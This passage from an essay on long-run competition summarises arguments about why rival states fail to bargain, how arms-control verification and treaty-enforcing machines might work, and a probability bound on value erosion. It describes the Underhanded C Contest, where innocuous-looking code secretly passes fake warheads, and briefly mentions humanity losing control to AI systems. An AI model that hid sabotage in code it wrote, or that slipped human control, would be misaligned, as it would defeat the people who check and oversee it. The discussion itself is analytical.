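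The first is hidden information. If state A believes it has an 80% chance of winning, it will insist on at least 70 points. If B believes the chances are even, it will give up no more than 60, so no deal will satisfy both. They could compare evidence, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and revealing the truth can also put a state at a disadvantage. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, many Russians had a very low opinion of Japan's army. Japan's leaders were willing to compromise, but the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its forces, and if Japan had revealed how it planned to win, the plan might no longer have worked.

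The second obstacle is that states can't bind themselves to keep their promises. Suppose a region is worth one point a year, and each year counts for 90% as much as the year before, so owning it forever is worth 10 points. A war settles who owns it, and each side loses one point by fighting. State B has a 60% chance of winning this year, but State A is growing fast, so B's chance will be only 20% from next year.

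- If B attacks now, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 points.
- If B waits, a war next year would be worth only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 point to it, so A will offer it no more than that. Even if A lets B have the whole region this year, B gets just 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 points.

So B attacks, although a better deal exists. If A gave B 55% of the region every year, B would get 5.5 points and A 4.5, which is more than the 3 that A can expect from war. But B knows that next year A will be strong enough to take the rest back. Even if B doesn't fear an invasion, the terms A will be able to demand in peacetime give B enough reason to attack.

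A country about to pull far ahead in AI or space industry would be in A's position. The uneven growth that might let one country rule the world would therefore also give its rivals a reason to attack early.

Fearon also considers disputes over things nobody can divide, such as a throne, but finds them a less convincing explanation for war, since states can usually compensate each other or take turns. Powell (2006) argues that these disputes are commitment problems too.

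### Inspections, deposits and treaty enforcers

Better technology might let rivals prove what they need to without revealing anything else. Nuclear inspectors already face this difficulty when they want to confirm that a country has dismantled a real warhead, but the country doesn't want them to learn how the warhead works.

In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution that borrows from cryptography. The country being inspected secretly preloads two sets of detectors with counts that exactly complement what a real warhead will add. If the object is real, all the detectors end up showing the same total, so the inspector learns only that the object matches. The country could try to cheat by preparing detectors to match a fake, so the inspector chooses at random which set to use on the object and which to use on a warhead that both sides accept as real. A cheat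 has at most an even chance of getting through each round, and at most about one chance in a thousand of getting through ten. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) describes how specialists at Sandia National Laboratories examined the idea.

Another approach is an "information barrier", a device that takes the sensitive measurement and displays only a yes or a no. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (2021) mentions several prototypes, including some for a joint project between Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Both sides have to trust the device, and therefore its software.

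The 2015 Underhanded C Contest tested how hard that might be. Contestants had to write software in C for an information barrier. The code had to look harmless to experts who read it and work properly in tests, but later accept objects that weren't warheads. A country could use such a program to get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. The winner, Linus Åkesson of Sweden, wrote short, readable code that changed how many bytes of data it compared, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass.

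The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* reports that inspectors could gain confidence in hardware by picking devices at random, buying parts anonymously or taking equipment apart, but that experts hadn't agreed on how to develop software both sides could trust. A stricter programming language might have ruled out Åkesson's trick. But even with a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, the two sides can misread the specification.

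Checking compliance with an agreement on digital minds might be even harder. A warhead contains material that is difficult to make and gives off radiation, but a forbidden copy of a digital mind could run on the same chips as a permitted one.

One way to make promises more credible is to require a deposit. The political scientist Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed that countries joining a climate treaty put large sums in escrow and lose the money if they broke the rules. If a country with a $10 trillion economy could make itself permanently 1% richer by cheating for a year, the gain would be worth $100 billion a year, or about $2 trillion in total at an interest rate of 5%. The deposit would have to be larger than that, or more than a fifth of the country's annual output. Someone would also have to hold the money where neither side could seize it. And a deposit would not deter a government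 that expected to rule the world afterwards, because it could expect to get the money back.

Bostrom and Shulman have suggested that rivals could jointly build "treaty bots", robots that would enforce an agreement whatever either side later wanted. In Fearon's example, such a robot could stop A from taking back B's 55%. But each side would have to help design the machine without being able to sabotage it, and Åkesson needed only a few lines of code to defeat a much simpler device.

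AI negotiators could search through complicated deals faster than diplomats and would be less likely to lose their tempers. Some writers expect very capable AI systems to cooperate almost perfectly, because they could show each other their code and rewrite themselves to keep their promises. Assadi doubts this because, if those systems resemble today's neural networks, they may learn little more about one another's intentions from reading code than we learn about a person's from a brain scan. Technology might also help with deception more than with honesty.

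### Whether rivals might want less from each other

Greater wealth could make compromise easier. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Center for the Governance of AI, argues that although rich neighbours are more tempting targets, people who are already rich care less about each extra dollar.

Growing richer could make leaders less willing to risk death for further gains. Suppose a leader's welfare is the number of times her income has doubled above subsistence, and death counts as zero. With four times a subsistence income, she has a welfare of two, and she would accept up to a one-in-three chance of death to raise it to three by doubling her income. With 1,024 times a subsistence income, she would accept at most a one-in-eleven chance. But this assumes that extra wealth matters less to her the more she has, as it does to people today. A mind that wanted as many copies of itself as possible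 might value its thousandth planet as much as its first, and competition could favour minds like that.

Rivals might also come to hold the same ideals. Some political disagreements may really be about facts that better research would settle. There might be moral truths that everyone eventually discovers, or people might reach similar values by thinking carefully even if no such truths exist. Assadi thinks each of these is possible but doesn't predict any of them.

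### The fishers of Alanya

People sometimes manage shared resources without a ruler. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel prize in economics for studying this, described how fishers in Alanya, Turkey, dealt with overfishing in the 1970s. They limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered places, far enough apart that boats didn't interfere with each other. Each licensed fisher drew lots for a starting place and moved one place along each day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones.

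A fisher could cheat only by taking somebody else's place, and the person whose turn it was would be there to object, so the fishers needed no inspectors. Similar arrangements for common land in Switzerland and Japan have lasted for centuries. At a much larger scale, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

Preventing an evolutionary future would be much harder. The fishers knew one another, lived in a country with police and courts, and could not take over the town by catching more fish for a year. States that gave up a military advantage would risk more, might not notice cheating in time, and would have no equivalent authority to turn to. Even centuries of success would not be enough, because selection can take thousands of years.

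The international AI agreements of 2026 commit countries and companies to much less. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signers, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to warn each other about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or shared limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. The same month, governments in Geneva agreed to begin drafting rules for autonomous weapons, but they haven't decided whether the rules will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The UN Secretary-General has asked countries to develop a global framework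 for AI risks within a year. None of this yet obliges any government or company to give up an advantage over its rivals.

### When nobody needs to agree

If defence had a strong enough advantage over attack, a society could keep practices that slow its growth without needing others to adopt them too. Its neighbours might grow faster and become more powerful, but they couldn't force it to change.

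Assadi's example is the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. Before ocean navigation improved, the farmers who displaced foragers elsewhere could not reach the most remote islands. The sea kept the farming states of Asia away, so the Andamanese didn't need a treaty with them. Some of the islanders still live by hunting and gathering.

The example also shows how such protection can end. Britain founded a permanent settlement on the islands in 1858, and disease and violence killed most of the people who lived nearby. The people of North Sentinel Island still live apart from everyone else, but the Indian navy could land there at any time, so they now depend on the Indian government's restraint and its law forbidding visits.

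A fixed defensive advantage gives only temporary protection if rivals keep growing faster than the defender. Suppose an attacker needs 100 times the defender's resources to win, and the two start out equal. If the defender's way of life makes its annual growth rate one percentage point lower than the attacker's, it is safe for about 460 years. If the gap is 0.1 points, it is safe for about 4,600 years. The protection could last indefinitely only if growth stopped or the advantage kept increasing. The distance between galaxies may be enough to protect defenders indefinitely.

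Defence also doesn't secure resources that nobody holds yet. Even if a society were perfectly safe at home, its rivals could still take the rest of the solar system, since the space treaties don't limit how much a country may use.

A defensive advantage can also help rivals who do want to agree. In Fearon's model, let A's chance of winning be f if it attacks first and s if it waits for B to attack. If the costs of war to A and B are a and b, as shares of what they are fighting over, both sides will keep the peace when A's share is between

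f − a and s + b

Suppose each side's costs are 0.1. If it makes no difference who attacks, f and s are both 0.5, and neither side gains by attacking as long as A's share is between 0.4 and 0.6. If defenders have the advantage, with f at 0.35 and s at 0.65, that range widens to between 0.25 and 0.75. If attackers have the advantage, with f at 0.65 and s at 0.35, A wants at least 0.55 and B will allow it no more than 0.45, so no division is safe from attack. Some divisions would still leave both sides better off than war, but neither side can trust the other to stick to one.

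### Assadi's lower bound

Assadi combines the three safeguards into a minimum probability. If the world must have at least one of them to avoid an evolutionary future, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi doesn't put numbers on these. Someone who gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 should think an evolutionary future at least 24% likely, since 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24. The figure could be higher because a world government might let competition continue.

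To dismiss the possibility, someone has to believe that the product of the three factors in the formula is at most the bound. If the factors are equal, each must be at most the cube root of the bound.

| Lower bound | Each factor, if equal | Chance that each safeguard appears if the earlier ones don't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.79 | 21% |
| 24% | 0.62 | 38% |
| 10% | 0.46 | 54% |
| 1% | 0.22 | 78% |
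| 0.1% | 0.10 | 90% |

To get the bound below 1%, a person would have to be about 78% confident that a world government will form, 78% confident that strong coordination will arise if it doesn't, and 78% confident in a defensive advantage if both fail. Being 99% sure of just one safeguard would also be enough. Given how little anyone knows about politics or weapons thousands of years from now, either kind of confidence seems hard to justify.

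Estimating each safeguard separately is an easy way to misuse the formula. Suppose technology is equally likely to favour attack or defence, and agreements fail 80% of the time if it favours attack but only 40% of the time if it favours defence. Agreements then fail 60% of the time overall. But two-thirds of those failures happen when technology favours attack, so the last factor is 0.67 instead of 0.5, and the bound rises from 24% to 32%. Links between safeguards can also lower the last factor. If no world government forms because nobody can conquer anyone else, technology is more likely to favour defence.

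The premise that an evolutionary future is inevitable if all three fail is too strong. Competition might happen to produce a world that people would have chosen anyway, which wouldn't count as an evolutionary future. Someone persuaded by Millidge's account of kindness might hope for this. Patient groups might compete successfully and keep their values, as Shulman and Christiano suggest, though Assadi thinks they would need secure defences before they could act on those values. Selection might also be too weak to matter if parents can't pass on their traits reliably, or if each type loses its advantage as it becomes common.

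If the failure of all three safeguards leads to an evolutionary future only 70% of the time, the minimum in the example falls from 24% to about 17%. But if 10% of futures with a safeguard also become evolutionary because nobody uses it well, that adds 7.6 percentage points and brings the total back to about 24%. So the premise can be wrong without making the danger negligible.

The bound also assumes that civilisation survives long enough. To account for the risk that people die out or lose control to AI systems first, Assadi multiplies the bound by the chance that neither happens. With a 20% chance of either, 24% becomes 0.24 × 0.8, or about 19%.

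### Whether effort here would help

A high probability doesn't by itself justify trying to lower it, because efforts to stop competition could make other dangers worse, above all tyranny. If a campaign raised the chance of a world government from 20% to 30%, the bound in the first example would fall from 24% to 21%. But if one world government in four became a lasting tyranny, the chance of tyranny would rise by 2.5 percentage points. That would cancel most of the benefit if the two outcomes were equally bad. If a campaign instead raised the chance of strong coordination from 40% to 50%, the bound would fall to 20% without putting anyone in charge of the world. Assadi says promoting coordination may be the more promising option.

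He is also unsure that any such campaign would achieve much. He measures the value of trying by how far the best achievable effort would lower the chance of value erosion, and he expects that reduction to be small compared with what people could do about more sudden dangers. He reasons that value erosion is most worrying if competition has usually shaped history more than leaders' wishes have. If so, people who now try to stop competition should expect to have little influence too.
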